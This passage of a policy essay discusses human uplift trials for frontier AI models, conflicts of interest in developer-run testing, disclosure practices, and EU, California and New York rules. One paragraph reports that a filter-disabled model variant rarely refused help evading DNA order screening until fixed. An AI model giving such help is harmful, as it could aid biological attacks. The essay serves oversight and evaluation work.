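The opposing argument is that safeguards restrict useful work because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. This carries some weight when the restrictions are broad, but an unnecessary safeguard is easier to correct than a missing one. A company can loosen a filter within days if a trial suggests it is unnecessary, but it cannot take back instructions an attacker has already received.

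Google's latest framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds an intermediate step: "tracked" capability levels, which prompt a proportionate assessment and response when a risk is significant but not yet critical. A company could use such a level to start building safeguards and recruiting for a trial at the same time. The trial's results would then help it decide how strict the safeguards should be.

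### Who runs the trials and what they publish

When a developer runs its own trial, it chooses the task, the cut-off and the interpretation, and it profits if the model looks safe enough to sell. Anthropic reduces this conflict of interest by having outside experts grade some of the work. But developers are also well placed to run these trials because they can provide unreleased models without safeguards and protect sensitive results.

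Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection. SecureBio found it with automated tests, but an independent uplift trial would need earlier access or would have to examine models already on the market. Either arrangement could work if the company could not choose which results to release.

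Companies differ greatly in what they disclose. Meta reported that it had run a trial with novices for Llama 4 but gave no results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI withheld the specific findings from its two experts' search for new biological threats because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is a good reason to withhold the ideas themselves, but not to leave out the number of participants, the time they had, the control group's success rate or the cut-off. The Mythos Preview card, for example, reports how many critical mistakes people made without revealing what the mistakes were.

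An independent reviewer with full access could see the rest and at least confirm that the published summary matches the detailed results. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, includes sections on independent external assessors and on qualified, adequately resourced evaluation teams.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. It does not specifically require uplift trials. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists "human uplift studies" as one possible method, alongside benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. Under the code, developers should also include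 a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they should generally involve independent outside evaluators.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons.

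New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not require uplift trials. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without testing its model with human participants, if its other evaluations were good enough.
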